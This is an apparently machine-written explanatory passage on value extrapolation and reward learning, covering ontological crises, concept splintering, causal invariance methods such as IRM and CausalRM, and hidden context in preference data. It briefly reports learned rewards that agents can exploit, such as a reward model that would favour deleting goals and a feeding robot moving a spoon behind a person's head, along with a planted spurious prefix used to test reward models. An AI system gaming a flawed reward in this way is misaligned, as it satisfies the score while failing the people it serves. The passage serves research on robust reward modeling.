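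Dai answered that people might eventually reach correct judgments through explicit reasoning if they had enough time and friendly company for discussion. But such reasoning is often wrong in the short and medium run, and perhaps only a few people who are especially good at it would succeed. Intuition and reasoning can check each other, since people feel confused when the two disagree. This check can fail when both err in the same direction, as in wishful thinking, or when people are so confident in one that it overrides the other. Dai suggested Nazism, conspiracy theories and cults as cases where some people defeated this check in others, and doubted that it would hold against stronger optimisation.

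Shah agreed on balance, but pointed out that explicit reasoning has generalised well to environments very different from those humans evolved in. Machine-learning models, by contrast, fail on adversarial examples very close to their training data.

This is good evidence against the strongest reading of Dai's second premise, but better evidence about facts than about values. Someone with a wrong theory of flight builds a plane that doesn't fly, while a wrong moral view may never lead to a comparable failure. People also had generations to get used to cities and printing, and Dai worries about changes that come faster than moral thinking can follow.

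People also disagree about whether reflection or instinct is safer. In a comment on another of Dai's posts, cousin_it argued that reflection is dangerous and that instinct keeps it in check. For example, a grand theory of society may imply that a class of people should be killed, while the person considering it has a gut feeling that this is wrong.

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) gives a different reason to doubt the second premise. Evolved agents have no single utility function, because evolution spread the pursuit of fitness over a huge variety of separate mechanisms. On this view, having many values keeps an intelligent agent adaptable and robust in an unpredictable world. If so, a new situation that defeats one mechanism may leave the others working. But this robustness helps an organism survive, which is different from helping it judge well. An irresistible entertainment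 also needs to capture only one mechanism, if that one is strong enough.

One reader asked how a person's values could be wrong, since they are the standard that an aligned AI should meet. Dai replied that some values seem more arbitrary than others, and that a value caused by a cosmic ray hitting the brain has less authority than one learned in childhood about familiar things. Judgments that come from random extrapolation are more like the value caused by the cosmic ray. The reader also expected to be indifferent between two alien situations rather than to rank them at random. On reflection, Dai suggested that values apply to people's mental models and not directly to physical reality, and that people therefore can't evaluate a situation too alien to model.

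### Ontological crises

An agent's ontology is its model of what exists. De Blanc (2011) explains in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* that an agent whose goal refers to things in one ontology has a problem when it adopts a better one. Suppose an agent's goal is to keep a room at a certain temperature, and it understands temperature as the movement of atoms. If it then learns quantum physics, its new model may not include atoms, and it can't tell which states of that model satisfy its goal. People go through something similar, as when a believer loses faith in God and has to rebuild the goals that depended on it (LessWrong, *Ontological crisis*).

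To avoid this problem, designers could define the goal in terms of the agent's sensory inputs, which stay the same when its model changes. De Blanc rejects this because designers care about the world, and an agent whose only goal is to receive certain inputs may tamper with whatever produces them.

De Blanc instead looks for a translation φ that assigns each state of the new model a probability distribution over states of the old one. The agent can then value a new state at the average of the old values, weighted by those probabilities. To find φ without relying on the names of the states, a program adjusts it and a translation in the other direction until the two models' behaviour matches as closely as possible. Translating a state, taking an action and translating back should give nearly the same result as taking the action directly, and the two models should predict similar sensor readings.

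He tested this on an agent in a corridor. The agent believes the corridor has four squares, wants to stand at the right end, and can sense only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then learns there are five squares. The best of ten runs matched the ends with the ends, the new second square with the old second, and the new fourth with the old third. It matched the middle square roughly half to the old second and half to the old third. The goal therefore carries over exactly, with a value of 1 at the right end and 0 everywhere else.

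The example works because the ends are easy to recognise in both models. If the agent had wanted to stand on the second square from the left, the same translation would give that square a value of 1 and the middle square about 0.5, although nothing in the original goal justifies the 0.5. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large models. He also proposes studying how people reinterpret their own values when their picture of the world changes.

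### How one concept becomes two

Armstrong's term "model splintering" covers a wider range of cases. *Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023) defines it as a shift in features or concepts as the world changes, and calls it ubiquitous. Armstrong's examples include honour, which was once clear enough to base a moral code on but later became hopelessly confused.

The concept of death became two concepts in the twentieth century, when mechanical ventilators began to keep the heart going in patients whose brains had permanently stopped working. For most of history, a person whose brain had stopped for good would also stop breathing, and the heart would stop within minutes, so doctors could treat a heartbeat and a working brain as signs of the same thing.

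Suppose a system learned from older judgments which patients count as alive. Let h be 1 if the heart is beating and 0 if not, let b be the same for the brain, and let the score be

r = a·h + (1 − a)·b,

where a is a number between 0 and 1 that the system has to learn.

| Patient | h | b | Old judgment | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart and brain both working | 1 | 1 | Alive | 1 |
| Heart and brain both stopped | 0 | 0 | Dead | 0 |
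| On a ventilator, brain permanently stopped | 1 | 0 | None | a |

Every value of a fits the old judgments perfectly, and a million more judgments like them wouldn't narrow it down. The ventilator patient could score anything from 0 to 1. A compromise score of 0.5 would match the view of hardly any doctor or relative, since most people in the dispute say the patient is either alive or dead.

In Armstrong's formal version, a reward function splinters when it has several natural extensions to the new model and they assign different rewards in cases that can arise. Adding detail to a model doesn't always cause splintering. For example, a system that starts recording patients' eye colour has a richer model, but no natural extension of "alive" depends on eye colour.

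The proposed remedy is concept extrapolation, which *Concept extrapolation key posts* describes as a skill that people have to some extent and that an aligned AI would need to a greater extent, because training data are always insufficient. In the example, the system would detect that its candidate rules agree on all the old patients but disagree about the new one. It could then ask people, or act cautiously by keeping the ventilator on, since that leaves the option of turning it off later. This approach requires answers only for the cases that come up, not a complete theory of life and death. But the system must have both features in its model, and CoinRun shows how easily a system can fail to detect that two goals have diverged.

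### Whether a settled judgment is a correct one

People eventually formed judgments about the ventilator patients. In 1968 a committee at Harvard Medical School proposed permanent loss of brain function as a criterion for death, and many countries now accept some version of it in law. A system trained today would find a fairly stable judgment function for these cases, where an earlier system would have found none.

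That stability is evidence that the judgment is right only to the extent that wrong judgments are less likely to become stable. Suppose correct verdicts settle 90% of the time and wrong ones 80%. Seeing a verdict settle should then raise someone's confidence in it from 50% to only 53%. If wrong verdicts settle just 30% of the time, their confidence should rise to 75%. Brain death calls for caution because the committee also argued that the old criteria caused controversy over obtaining organs for transplant. A practical need like that would help the new criterion spread whether or not it was correct.

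A developer could look for better evidence by giving different groups different analogies for the same case. If people who start by comparing the teddy bears to pets agree with people who start by comparing them to servants, the verdict depends less on which analogy they happened to be given.

This can't remove an influence that everyone shares. Evolutionary debunking arguments hold that natural selection shaped moral judgments to favour reproduction rather than to track moral truth, so even universal agreement is weak evidence that a judgment is true. Dale and Saad, in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, note that such arguments support drastic changes to human values, and propose using them to test alignment methods. A system that abandons its values when it encounters such an argument would probably be vulnerable to other kinds of failure.

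All of this assumes that there is a correct answer. In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, Carlsmith describes philosophy partly as a way to extend human concepts to cases outside the range in which they formed. Different ways of extending a concept can give different verdicts, and Carlsmith suggests that people may prefer one way because it is theirs, not because it is objectively correct. In that case, a judgment's stability counts in its favour if people reached it by their own method. But people may not clearly understand that method, which makes it hard to tell whether an AI system has learned it or only learned to imitate its past results.

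Dai has more recently argued that settling such questions seems to need a breakthrough in metaphilosophy, the study of how to do philosophy, that convinces everyone of the right way to reflect on values. One reply to *A conflict between AI alignment and philosophical competence*, a forum post from December 2025, imagines dividing the work in the meantime. Some systems would research philosophy without any sense of themselves as agents, others would draw on that research to plan on behalf of people, and simple tools would follow instructions. The system that questions human values would then be separate from the one that acts on them, though the commenter allows that some version of the conflict might remain.

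## Which conditional causal reasoning expects to hold

Any system that reuses old judgments, correct or not, needs a reason to expect them to hold. Probability theory alone doesn't supply one, because P(x) P(j|x) and P(j) P(x|j) are equally valid ways to factor the same joint distribution. Schölkopf and colleagues argue that the direction of cause and effect shows which factor to trust. A pattern can predict well and still fail once somebody changes the circumstances. In their example, the number of storks predicts the human birth rate, but bringing in more storks wouldn't raise it.

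### From situation to judgment

The argument assumes that a situation causes a judgment. A rater reads a prompt and an answer and then gives a verdict, which can't alter the text. Predicting judgments from situations is therefore causal learning, because it goes from cause to effect. Many other prediction problems go from effect to cause, which Schölkopf and colleagues call anticausal learning. For example, someone who decides to write a 7 produces an image of a 7, and software that reads handwriting infers the intended digit from the image.

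The second premise is that the process turning causes into effects doesn't depend on how common each cause is. Schölkopf and colleagues call this the independence of mechanism and input. *Causality for Machine Learning* (Schölkopf, 2019) gives the example of weather stations in Austria and Switzerland. The two countries have stations at different heights, but a given altitude goes with a similar temperature in both because the physics is the same. Predicting altitude from temperature doesn't carry over in the same way, because the likely altitude of a station averaging 5°C depends on how many high stations the country has.

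P(j|x) should therefore stay the same when P(x) changes, while P(x|j) should generally change. In the blunt-answer example, 90% of approvals concern casual prompts before the mix of prompts reverses. Afterwards 37% do (14 of every 38), even though everyone judges the same way as before.

This makes label shift a poor default assumption for approval ratings. Label shift would require users to send a different mix of prompts, and there is no reason a stricter mood among raters should change what users send. The stricter mood could still lower the odds of approval by the same factor everywhere, as label shift would.

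The second premise is less secure for people than for physics. Schölkopf and colleagues defend it for natural mechanisms that work the same way whatever goes into them, such as the way cells cut and join genetic messages. But people notice what they are shown, and there is some evidence that how common a case is affects how they judge it. Schölkopf and colleagues also say their paper proves no theorems. The argument gives a reason to expect P(j|x) to hold but does not guarantee it.

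It also assumes that nothing hidden affects both the situation and the judgment. Suppose an assistant learns which users like bluntness and gives blunt answers mostly to them. Approval of blunt answers will be high, but it would fall if the assistant gave them to everyone. Schölkopf describes a similar case in vision. The brain assumes that objects don't depend on where the viewer stands, and a virtual-reality headset creates its illusions by tracking the viewer's head and redrawing the scene to match.

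If the mix of situations contains no information about how people judge them, unjudged examples can't improve an estimate of P(j|x). This seems to conflict with Wu and Choudhury's results, where unjudged examples made reward models more accurate. The network probably learned from those examples which situations it would face, so training could favour features that work there too. This can correct errors in the network's approximation of the judgment function, but it can't supply judgments that people haven't given.

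### When values cause actions

Some systems learn from what people do instead of asking for verdicts. Inverse reinforcement learning, for example, infers a reward function that would explain a person's actions. Here values cause actions, so the system infers the cause from its effect. The conditional that should hold is P(action|values), a model of how people with given values choose.

Suppose people who value their health choose salad over chips 80% of the time, and other people do so 40% of the time. In an office canteen where half the customers value their health, someone who picks salad has a 67% chance of being one of them. In a gym café where 90% of customers value their health, the chance is 95%. Only the 80% and the 40% carry over from the canteen to the gym café.

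These rates stop holding if the way people choose changes. Suppose the canteen moves the salads to the front and the two rates rise to 90% and 80%, though customers' values stay the same. Salads now make up 85% of all choices, up from 60%. Under the old rates, they would make up only 80% even if every customer valued health. The best guess of a system that still uses the old rates is therefore that every customer now values health.

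The Bradley-Terry formula is also a model of how people choose. A company relies on that model when it treats the formula's scores as a measure of raters' values. If the company only wants to predict the next choice, it can check the predictions directly.

### Why behaviour fits any values

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that what we infer about a person's values depends heavily on how we model their choices. The paper describes a person by a reward function R, which represents their values, and a planner p, which turns those values into behaviour and includes all their biases. Any pair (p, R) with p(R) = π explains the observed behaviour π.

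Consider someone who takes cake with lunch every day.

| Values | Way of choosing | Predicted behaviour | What a helper should bring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likes cake | Takes the most valued option | Takes cake | Cake |
| Dislikes cake | Takes the least valued option | Takes cake | Something else |
| Doesn't care | Takes cake regardless of values | Takes cake | Anything |

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that, for any reward function and any behaviour, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function. A planner that ignores the reward and always produces the observed behaviour, as in the last row, is enough to prove this. They assume the observer already knows exactly what the person would do in every state, so watching for longer can't help. They also draw on an earlier result by Everitt and colleagues about agents that don't know the true reward. Whatever such an agent does,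 some reward function makes its loss at least half of the worst possible loss.

Preferring simple explanations doesn't rule out the strange ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a planner and its reward. A program for the second row is the program for the first with two minus signs added, one for the values and one for the way of choosing. The two programs are almost the same length, so we can't use simplicity to distinguish a person's values from their opposite.

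The true explanation may even be longer than the absurd ones. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A realistic planner has to contain such details for hundreds of biases, while the planner in the last row only has to list what the person does. Armstrong and Mindermann offer this part as a conjecture. All their comparisons of length depend on choosing a reasonable programming language, which has no agreed definition.

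None of this prevents a system from learning P(j|x), because all three rows predict the same behaviour. It becomes a problem when the system has to serve people's values better than they do themselves, for instance by correcting a mistake. People do this for one another every day, and they often agree about who is making a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that they didn't learn from observation, which they call normative assumptions. One such assumption could be that people who regret a choice probably chose badly. Regret is also behaviour, so the data can't show that this interpretation of it is right.

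### Finding features that work everywhere

In practice, a reward model relies on features such as accuracy, tone or length. Let z stand for some features of a situation, and let e stand for the environment the data come from, such as a website, a language or a year. Causal invariance means that

P(j|z,e) = P(j|z) for every environment e.

Once someone knows the features, learning which environment a case came from doesn't change the probability of a judgment.

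Suppose readers at an encyclopaedia site and a homework site approve of 80% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones, regardless of length. Half the answers at each site are long. At the encyclopaedia site, 90% of long answers are correct, but at the homework site only 30% are. At both sites, half the short answers are correct.

| | Encyclopaedia site | Homework site |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of correct answers | 80% | 80% |
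| Approval of wrong answers | 20% | 20% |
| Approval of long answers | 74% | 38% |
| Approval of short answers | 50% | 50% |
| Approval overall | 62% | 44% |

Length is a spurious feature here. A reward model trained only on data from the encyclopaedia site could learn to score long answers higher, and it would then give higher scores to the less popular kind of answer on the homework site.

*Causal inference using invariant prediction* (Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2015) uses this difference to search for causes. Its method tests every set of candidate features and keeps the sets whose relationship to the outcome is the same in all environments. It reports only the features that appear in every set it keeps. In the example, correctness passes the test both on its own and together with length. Length alone fails. Using no features also fails, because overall approval differs between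 the sites. Correctness is the only feature in both remaining sets, so the method reports it as a cause.

The method is conservative when the data are uninformative. If both environments were encyclopaedia sites with the same mix of answers, every set would pass, including the empty one, and the method would report no causes. With enough variation between environments, it can find all the causes, even if nobody knows what makes the environments differ.

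The method of Peters and colleagues needs the recorded features to include all the direct causes of the outcome. If one is missing, the relationship between the remaining features and the outcome may change from one environment to another. Peters and colleagues mainly treat linear relationships without hidden causes. They also require that the mechanism producing the outcome stay the same across environments. When the outcome is a human judgment, the answers being judged may differ between environments, but readers must respond to the same features in the same way.

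### From a list of features to a neural network

A prompt and its answer are text, not a list of candidate features. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019), usually shortened to IRM, extends the idea to features that a model constructs for itself. The model turns each situation x into a representation Φ(x), and a classifier w predicts the judgment from that. As *Invariant Risk Minimization Games* (2020) sets out the condition, one classifier must have the lowest possible loss in every training environment at once. In symbols, the method chooses Φ and w to minimise

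Σ_e R_e(w∘Φ), subject to w ∈ argmin_v R_e(v∘Φ) for every e,

where R_e is the average loss in environment e. A representation that records only correctness passes, because the best predictions are 80% and 20% at both sites. A representation that records only length fails, because the best prediction for long answers is 74% at one site and 38% at the other.

Checking the condition exactly would mean finding the best classifier for every environment each time the representation changes, and *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021) calls the problem generally infeasible. The practical version, IRMv1, instead adds a penalty based on how quickly the loss in each environment would change if all the predictions were scaled slightly up or down. The main theoretical guarantee covers linear models trained in sufficiently diverse environments, so it excludes most neural networks.

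The penalty is much easier to satisfy than the original condition. Suppose a model predicts 0% approval for every long answer and 50% for every short one. The penalty is zero, because multiplying 0 by another number still gives 0 and 50% is already right for short answers at both sites. Yet the model uses only length and is badly wrong about long answers. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) show in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* that this kind of gap can make the practical method miss natural invariances even in very simple problems, and do worse than ordinary training in new environments. They also find that the method is extremely sensitive to random variation in the sample.

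In the length example, the bad model's loss is so high that training would prefer a model that uses correctness. But *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020) proves that under mild conditions a model using only spurious features can satisfy the constraint and have a lower loss than the best invariant model, so training would prefer the wrong one. Cheng et al. (2026), in *Invariant Gradient Alignment for Robust Reasoning Distillation*, note that such failures depend on the number of environments and spurious dimensions. They describe one later variant, which equalises the loss across environments, as more stable in practice. However, *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* gives similar settings where the alternatives available in 2020 also fail.

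These methods have also had modest results in practice. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) summarises tests on image benchmarks in which carefully tuned ordinary training beat many methods designed for new environments. Researchers later found similar results on WILDS, a benchmark for shifts of this kind. Most of this evidence comes from classifying images or tables, so it doesn't settle how well the methods would work on preferences. Still, it means a developer can't assume a reward model has found the causes of people's judgments just because its training included an invariance penalty.

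### High accuracy for the wrong reasons

Reward models had shown this weakness before most developers used them for chatbots. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (Michaud, Gleave and Russell, 2020) describes a reward model trained on a simple game where an agent earns 1 point by moving onto a goal block. The agent covers the block when it arrives, so the model learned to give a reward whenever no goal was visible. When the researchers deleted the goal from the picture, the model gave nearly full reward. Agents trained on this reward still did well, even in a version with two goals. But if the game had contained an object that deleted goals, the learned reward would have led the agent to that object.

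*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) studied the problem in three simulated robot tasks. A known true reward generated the preferences, so the judgment function couldn't have changed. The reward models learned from 52,326 comparisons and predicted new comparisons accurately, but robots trained with these models often failed.

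| Task | Accuracy on new comparisons | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 97% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a person | 98% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 93% | 1% | 97% |

In the feeding task, nearly all the examples showed the spoon in front of the person's face. The reward model learned to favour a lower signed difference between spoon and mouth, when it should have favoured a smaller distance. The two rules agree as long as the spoon is in front. The robot followed the learned rule and moved the spoon past the mouth to behind the person's head, which the reward model rated above successful feeding.

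Tien and colleagues also removed features that did not affect the true reward, such as the speed of the robot's joints in the reaching task. Performance improved greatly, but accuracy on new comparisons rose only slightly. In some experiments, higher accuracy went with worse behaviour. A company that checks its reward model only on comparisons like those in the training data can therefore miss the problem.

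Spurious features can gain weight even in a very simple model with plenty of data. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) simulates people who ignore length and whose approval is twice an answer's content score plus random noise. The reward model has an exact measure of length but only a noisy measure of content. If better content tends to come in longer answers, length gives the model extra information about content. If content and length each have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.6, and the error in measuring content also has a variance of 1, the best-fitting weights are about 0.78 for content and 0.73 for length. With a perfect measure of content, they would be 2 and 0.

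The paper's correction removes the part of the relationship that runs through length, and the weight on length falls to about zero. This is right in the simulation because its designers gave length no effect. But real readers often care about length, and the same correction would remove something they value.

### CausalRM and rewrites that flip preferences

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, try to remove spurious features without naming them in advance. Their method, CausalRM, splits a language model's internal representation of a prompt and response into two parts. The part they call causal predicts the reward and is penalized for carrying more information than this requires. A second network learns to predict people's preferences from the "non-causal" part, while training adjusts the representation to make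 those predictions fail. A third network reconstructs the original representation from both parts together, which prevents either part from discarding everything.

They trained it on mathematics problems and on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. The table shows how often it and a standard reward model each ranked the preferred response higher.

| Test | Standard | CausalRM |
|---|---|---|
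| Mathematics, familiar datasets | 67.9% | 70.1% |
| Mathematics, new datasets | 83.0% | 85.6% |
| Dialogue, familiar datasets | 70.6% | 72.3% |
| Dialogue, new datasets | 59.7% | 62.3% |

The improvements are consistent but small. The average also includes one new dialogue dataset on which CausalRM scored only 53.9%, little better than guessing. The effect on trained language models was larger. Those trained with CausalRM correctly answered 89.6% of problems in the new mathematics datasets, compared with 83.1% for those trained with the standard reward model, though an earlier method, GoalRM, reached 88.5%.

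In a more revealing test, Yang and colleagues planted a spurious feature by adding the words "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of the preferred responses in the dialogue training data and 20% of the rejected ones. When only one response in a pair had the prefix, it was the preferred one 94% of the time. In the test data, the prefix appeared equally often on both kinds of response. The standard reward model's accuracy on familiar datasets fell by 11.4 percentage points, compared with 1.7 for CausalRM.

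It isn't clear that CausalRM achieves this by separating causes from other features. It has no environments to compare, and a prefix that predicts preferences so well satisfies the training objective for the "causal" part. The second network also pushes such a feature out of the "non-causal" part. An earlier method, InfoRM, limits the information in the representation but doesn't split it, and lost only 4.0 points. Much of the protection may therefore come from that limit, which could discourage the model from relying on the prefix even if nothing identifies the prefix as spurious.

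*Preference Instability in Reward Models* reports how often rewrites with the same substance flip a reward model's preference. In comparisons that four reward models had ranked correctly, GPT-4o reworded the parts of each response that most affected the score. This reversed 28% to 64% of the preferences, depending on the model and dataset. Appending a warning to the better response and an endorsement to the worse one reversed 24% to 99%.

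The researchers searched for rewrites that flipped the preference, so these error rates are not typical. They continued rewording for up to 15 rounds, stopping once the preference flipped, and tried up to five sets of appended phrases on each pair. The appended phrases are also a doubtful test of invariance. One example adds a warning that the response "may be harmful or misleading" to a correct date for the signing of the Declaration of Independence. A reader who didn't know the date might reasonably trust that answer less. Rewording is the better test, and *Preference Instability in Reward Models* found that the reversals it caused were harder to correct. On one dataset, a correction to a leading reward model restored 81% of the preferences reversed by the phrases but only 21% of those reversed by rewording.

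*reWordBench* (2025) uses a fixed set of changes, and found that minor ones sometimes pushed leading reward models well below chance accuracy. Training a reward model to give similar scores to paraphrases cut the loss of accuracy by about half on one difficult set of conversations, and also helped with changes not included in the training. Developers decide which changes shouldn't matter, so they don't need several environments, but they do need to know how people judge. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025), which reproduced the benchmark's 28 transformations, notes that some may not perfectly preserve meaning.

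### When the judges are the environments

Comparing different people is another way to get different environments. Ovinnikov, Bykovets and Buhmann (2024), in *Learning Causally Invariant Reward Functions from Diverse Demonstrations*, treat each expert who demonstrates a task as a separate environment. Pooling the demonstrations can teach a system that one expert's habits are part of the task, so their method favours rewards that explain all the experts equally well. Agents trained on these rewards did better after the researchers changed the simulated world's dynamics.

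Keeping only invariant features works if all the experts share one goal and their differences are incidental, as Ovinnikov and colleagues assume. It is riskier for values. Suppose 70% of readers at one site approve of blunt answers, but only 30% do at another. Because the effect of bluntness on approval differs between the sites, the method would ignore bluntness at both, although both groups care about it. Comparing people whose judgment functions differ also violates Peters and colleagues' condition, because the mechanism that produces the outcome then differs between environments.

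The same condition limits what past invariance can show about the future. Suppose a confident tone has always raised readers' approval by the same amount at a hundred websites covering every topic and language. Then a widely reported series of confident mistakes by AI systems makes readers everywhere suspicious of that tone. The earlier test couldn't have predicted this because, although its environments varied in what people read, none included people who had been through those events.

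Confidence may well have been a real cause of approval before the change, so calling it spurious in hindsight would be wrong. Collecting judgments from different years would help if readers had changed in a similar way before, but old data contain no evidence about a change that has never happened before.

Schölkopf proposes that small changes usually affect only a few causal mechanisms. If that is true of people, readers who come to distrust a confident tone may still want correct answers, and a developer who had modelled the effects of accuracy and tone separately would need new judgments only about tone. But the proposal is still a hypothesis about causal systems in general, and a loss of trust could easily change how readers respond to accuracy, length and tone together.

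## What judgments depend on besides the case at hand

Suppose 90% of experts and 20% of novices approve of a medical answer full of jargon. If experts make up 80% of the raters, overall approval is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 76%. If the company then replaces experts with novices until experts make up only 20% of the raters, approval of the same answer, P(j|x), falls to 34%, even though nobody changed their mind.

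This counts as concept drift, but it becomes covariate shift if the company records each rater's expertise as part of the situation. Experts approve the answer 90% of the time and novices 20%, both before and after, and only the mix of experts and novices has changed. So whether the judgment function stays the same depends partly on how much x includes.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) calls a missing factor like expertise "hidden context", meaning any information that affects people's feedback but that the learned model doesn't receive. Its examples include the rater's identity, the day of the week, random errors in a person's assessment, and the purpose of a comparison. Anthropic's preference data, for instance, combine choices by raters who looked for helpful responses with choices by raters who looked for harmless ones. A reward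 model trained on both sets doesn't receive information about which purpose a given rater had.

In *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, Gârbacea (2026) adds that preferences depend on the type of task, culture, and circumstances such as urgency or stress. Someone casually exploring a topic wants a different answer than they would before a critical decision. Gârbacea argues that training on pooled preferences serves an average user who may not exist. If 60% of users share the majority preference on each of formality, detail and directness, and the three preferences are unrelated, only 22% of users are in the majority on all three. Gârbacea therefore wants models that adapt to each user within fixed safety limits, but acknowledges that this risks filter bubbles and manipulation.

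Recording more facts about the context can make P(j|x) steadier, but each added fact makes overlap harder to achieve. Ten yes-or-no facts about the rater and the purpose give 1,024 combinations, so a dataset of 300,000 judgments has fewer than 300 for each combination on average, and dividing them by situation leaves even fewer.

### When users write the prompts they judge

Hidden context causes a further problem when it affects which situations a person sees. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar analyse this with the potential-outcomes framework, which statisticians use to study questions such as how a patient would have done on a different drug. Here the treatment is a prompt x with two responses, y and y′, and the outcome is which response the person chooses. Each person has a potential choice L(x; y, y′) for every prompt and pair of responses, including those they never see. A reward model has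 to predict the average of these potential choices, and Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give three conditions that make this possible.

- **Consistency:** the recorded choice is the person's potential choice for the texts they saw. A form that saved some clicks under the wrong response would break this.
- **Unconfoundedness:** people's potential choices are statistically independent of which texts they receive.
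- **Positivity:** every prompt and pair of responses has some chance of appearing. This is overlap under another name.

Together they imply that

E[L(x; y, y′)] = E[L | X = x, Y = y, Y′ = y′].

The left side is the average choice if everyone judged these texts, and the right side is the average recorded choice among the people who did judge them. Positivity ensures that there are such people. Unconfoundedness means that their potential choices have the same average as everyone's, and consistency means that their recorded choices are their potential choices for these texts.

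Chatbot users often break the second condition, because they write a prompt themselves and then choose between the responses to it. In Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's example, medical experts ask about niche topics, receive answers full of jargon, and like jargon more than other users do. Suppose 90% of experts and 20% of other users approve of jargon. If half of all users are experts, but experts make up 80% of those who receive jargon, its recorded approval will be 76%. If the company therefore gives everyone jargon, approval will be only 55%.

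The company could avoid this by estimating approval separately for experts and novices, as long as each group has some chance of seeing each kind of text. If novices never receive jargon, the company can't learn that only 20% of them like it, however much data it collects. Assigning prompts at random would also remove the bias, although the two groups would still disagree.

Positivity almost never holds for whole texts, so Kobalczyk and van der Schaar replace it with two conditions on features. Latent sufficiency means that a text affects people's judgments only through certain features, such as the type of task or the correctness of the response. Latent positivity means that every combination of these features has some chance of appearing. A reward model can then score a new text using people's judgments of old texts with the same features. Latent positivity is still hard to meet. For example,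 complete answers are rarely short, so ordinary data contain few judgments of answers that are both.

The researchers measured this difficulty on UltraFeedback, which has separate scores for truthfulness and instruction-following. A formula chose the better response in each pair, giving truthfulness a weight of one quarter and instruction-following three quarters. They then varied the correlation between the two qualities in the training pairs, which is 0.63 in the full dataset. On new pairs in which one response was more truthful and the other followed instructions better, the reward model's accuracy was 64.5% when the qualities were uncorrelated in training and 57.8% when the correlation was 0.9. Accuracy on new pairs that resembled the training data fell only from 69.3% to 67.6%, so an ordinary test would have missed most of the problem.

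A second experiment used Anthropic's data, in which raters had one of two purposes. Those looking for harmlessness mostly judged responses to prompts that tried to provoke harmful behaviour, and those looking for helpfulness judged responses to ordinary requests. Siththaranjan and colleagues had created artificial labels for the missing combinations, such as a helpfulness judgment on a provocative prompt. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar varied how often the purpose matched the type of prompt in training, and gave the models the purpose each time. The table shows accuracy on comparisons where the purpose and the type of prompt did not match.

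| Training comparisons that match | Basic model | Separate outputs | Separate outputs and adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60.0% | 62.9% | 63.7% |
| 70% | 58.4% | 60.6% | 62.3% |
| 90% | 55.9% | 56.3% | 58.9% |
| 100% | 54.9% | 53.8% | 53.5% |

The basic model takes the purpose as an additional input. The second model represents each text the same way regardless of purpose, but has a separate output for each purpose. In the third, another network learns to predict the purpose from that representation, and training adjusts the representation to make the prediction fail. This discourages the model from treating the type of prompt as a cause of the judgment.

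Without any mismatched comparisons, the three models did little better than guessing, and the most elaborate did slightly worse than the other two. Raising the share of mismatched comparisons from 0 to 10% improved the third model by 5.4 points, and raising it to 50% added another 4.8. A company could probably get much of the benefit by having each group of raters judge a small sample of the other group's prompts, but it would need to know each rater's purpose, which ordinary chat logs don't record. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar suggest asking people to give a short reason for their choice.

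### How pooled choices become a score

If the company never learns who its raters are or what they want, the reward model still has to give each response one score. Siththaranjan and colleagues worked out how that score combines the raters' different preferences. Let u(a,z) be how much a judge in context z likes response a, and let p(a,b) be the probability that a randomly chosen judge likes a better than b, counting a tie as one half. The Borda count of a response is its average probability of winning against the available responses:

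BC(a) = (1/n) Σ_b p(a,b),

where n is the number of responses. The name comes from a voting rule in which each voter gives more points to candidates they rank higher. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that Bradley-Terry scores put responses in the same order as their Borda counts, provided that comparisons are unlimited and every pair is equally likely to come up. Munos and colleagues' result about average win rates also covers data in which some responses are more common than others.

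Suppose a company compares a technical answer, a plain answer, and a padded version of the plain one. Experts prefer them in that order. Novices also prefer the plain answer to the padded one, but they rank the technical answer last. The table shows how often each answer beats the others on average.

| Answer | 60% experts | 70% experts | 60% experts, no padded answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | 60% | 70% | 60% |
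| Plain | 70% | 65% | 40% |
| Padded | 20% | 15% | – |

When 60% of the judges are experts, most judges prefer the technical answer, but the plain answer gets the highest score because everyone prefers it to the padded one. Without any judge changing their mind, the technical answer comes first if the company drops the padded answer or if experts become more than two thirds of the judges.

The experts could also get the result they want by misreporting their preferences. If they all claimed to prefer the padded answer to the plain one, the plain answer's average would fall to 40% and the technical answer would win. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that raters who want to influence the model therefore have an incentive to lie.

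Borda counts also don't measure how strongly people feel. In another of their examples, a chatbot helps students apply to college. Most of its users have high incomes and don't want to read about Pell Grants, a form of US aid for low-income students. Suppose 80% of users prefer other content by 1 point, while the other 20% prefer the grant information by 10. On average, users prefer the grant information by 1.2 points, but it loses 80% of comparisons, so the chatbot learns to leave it out.

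Their remedy, distributional preference learning, estimates a range of possible scores for each response. A wide range suggests that something missing from the data affects the judgment. On Anthropic's data, the method detected the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness without information about which raters had which purpose. Penalising responses with uncertain scores also made the reward model much less likely to prefer answers to jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a chatbot into harmful behaviour. But a wide range only shows that judges disagree, so a chatbot would still need to find out whether the student asking about college is one of the 20%.

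### Stating the preference in the prompt

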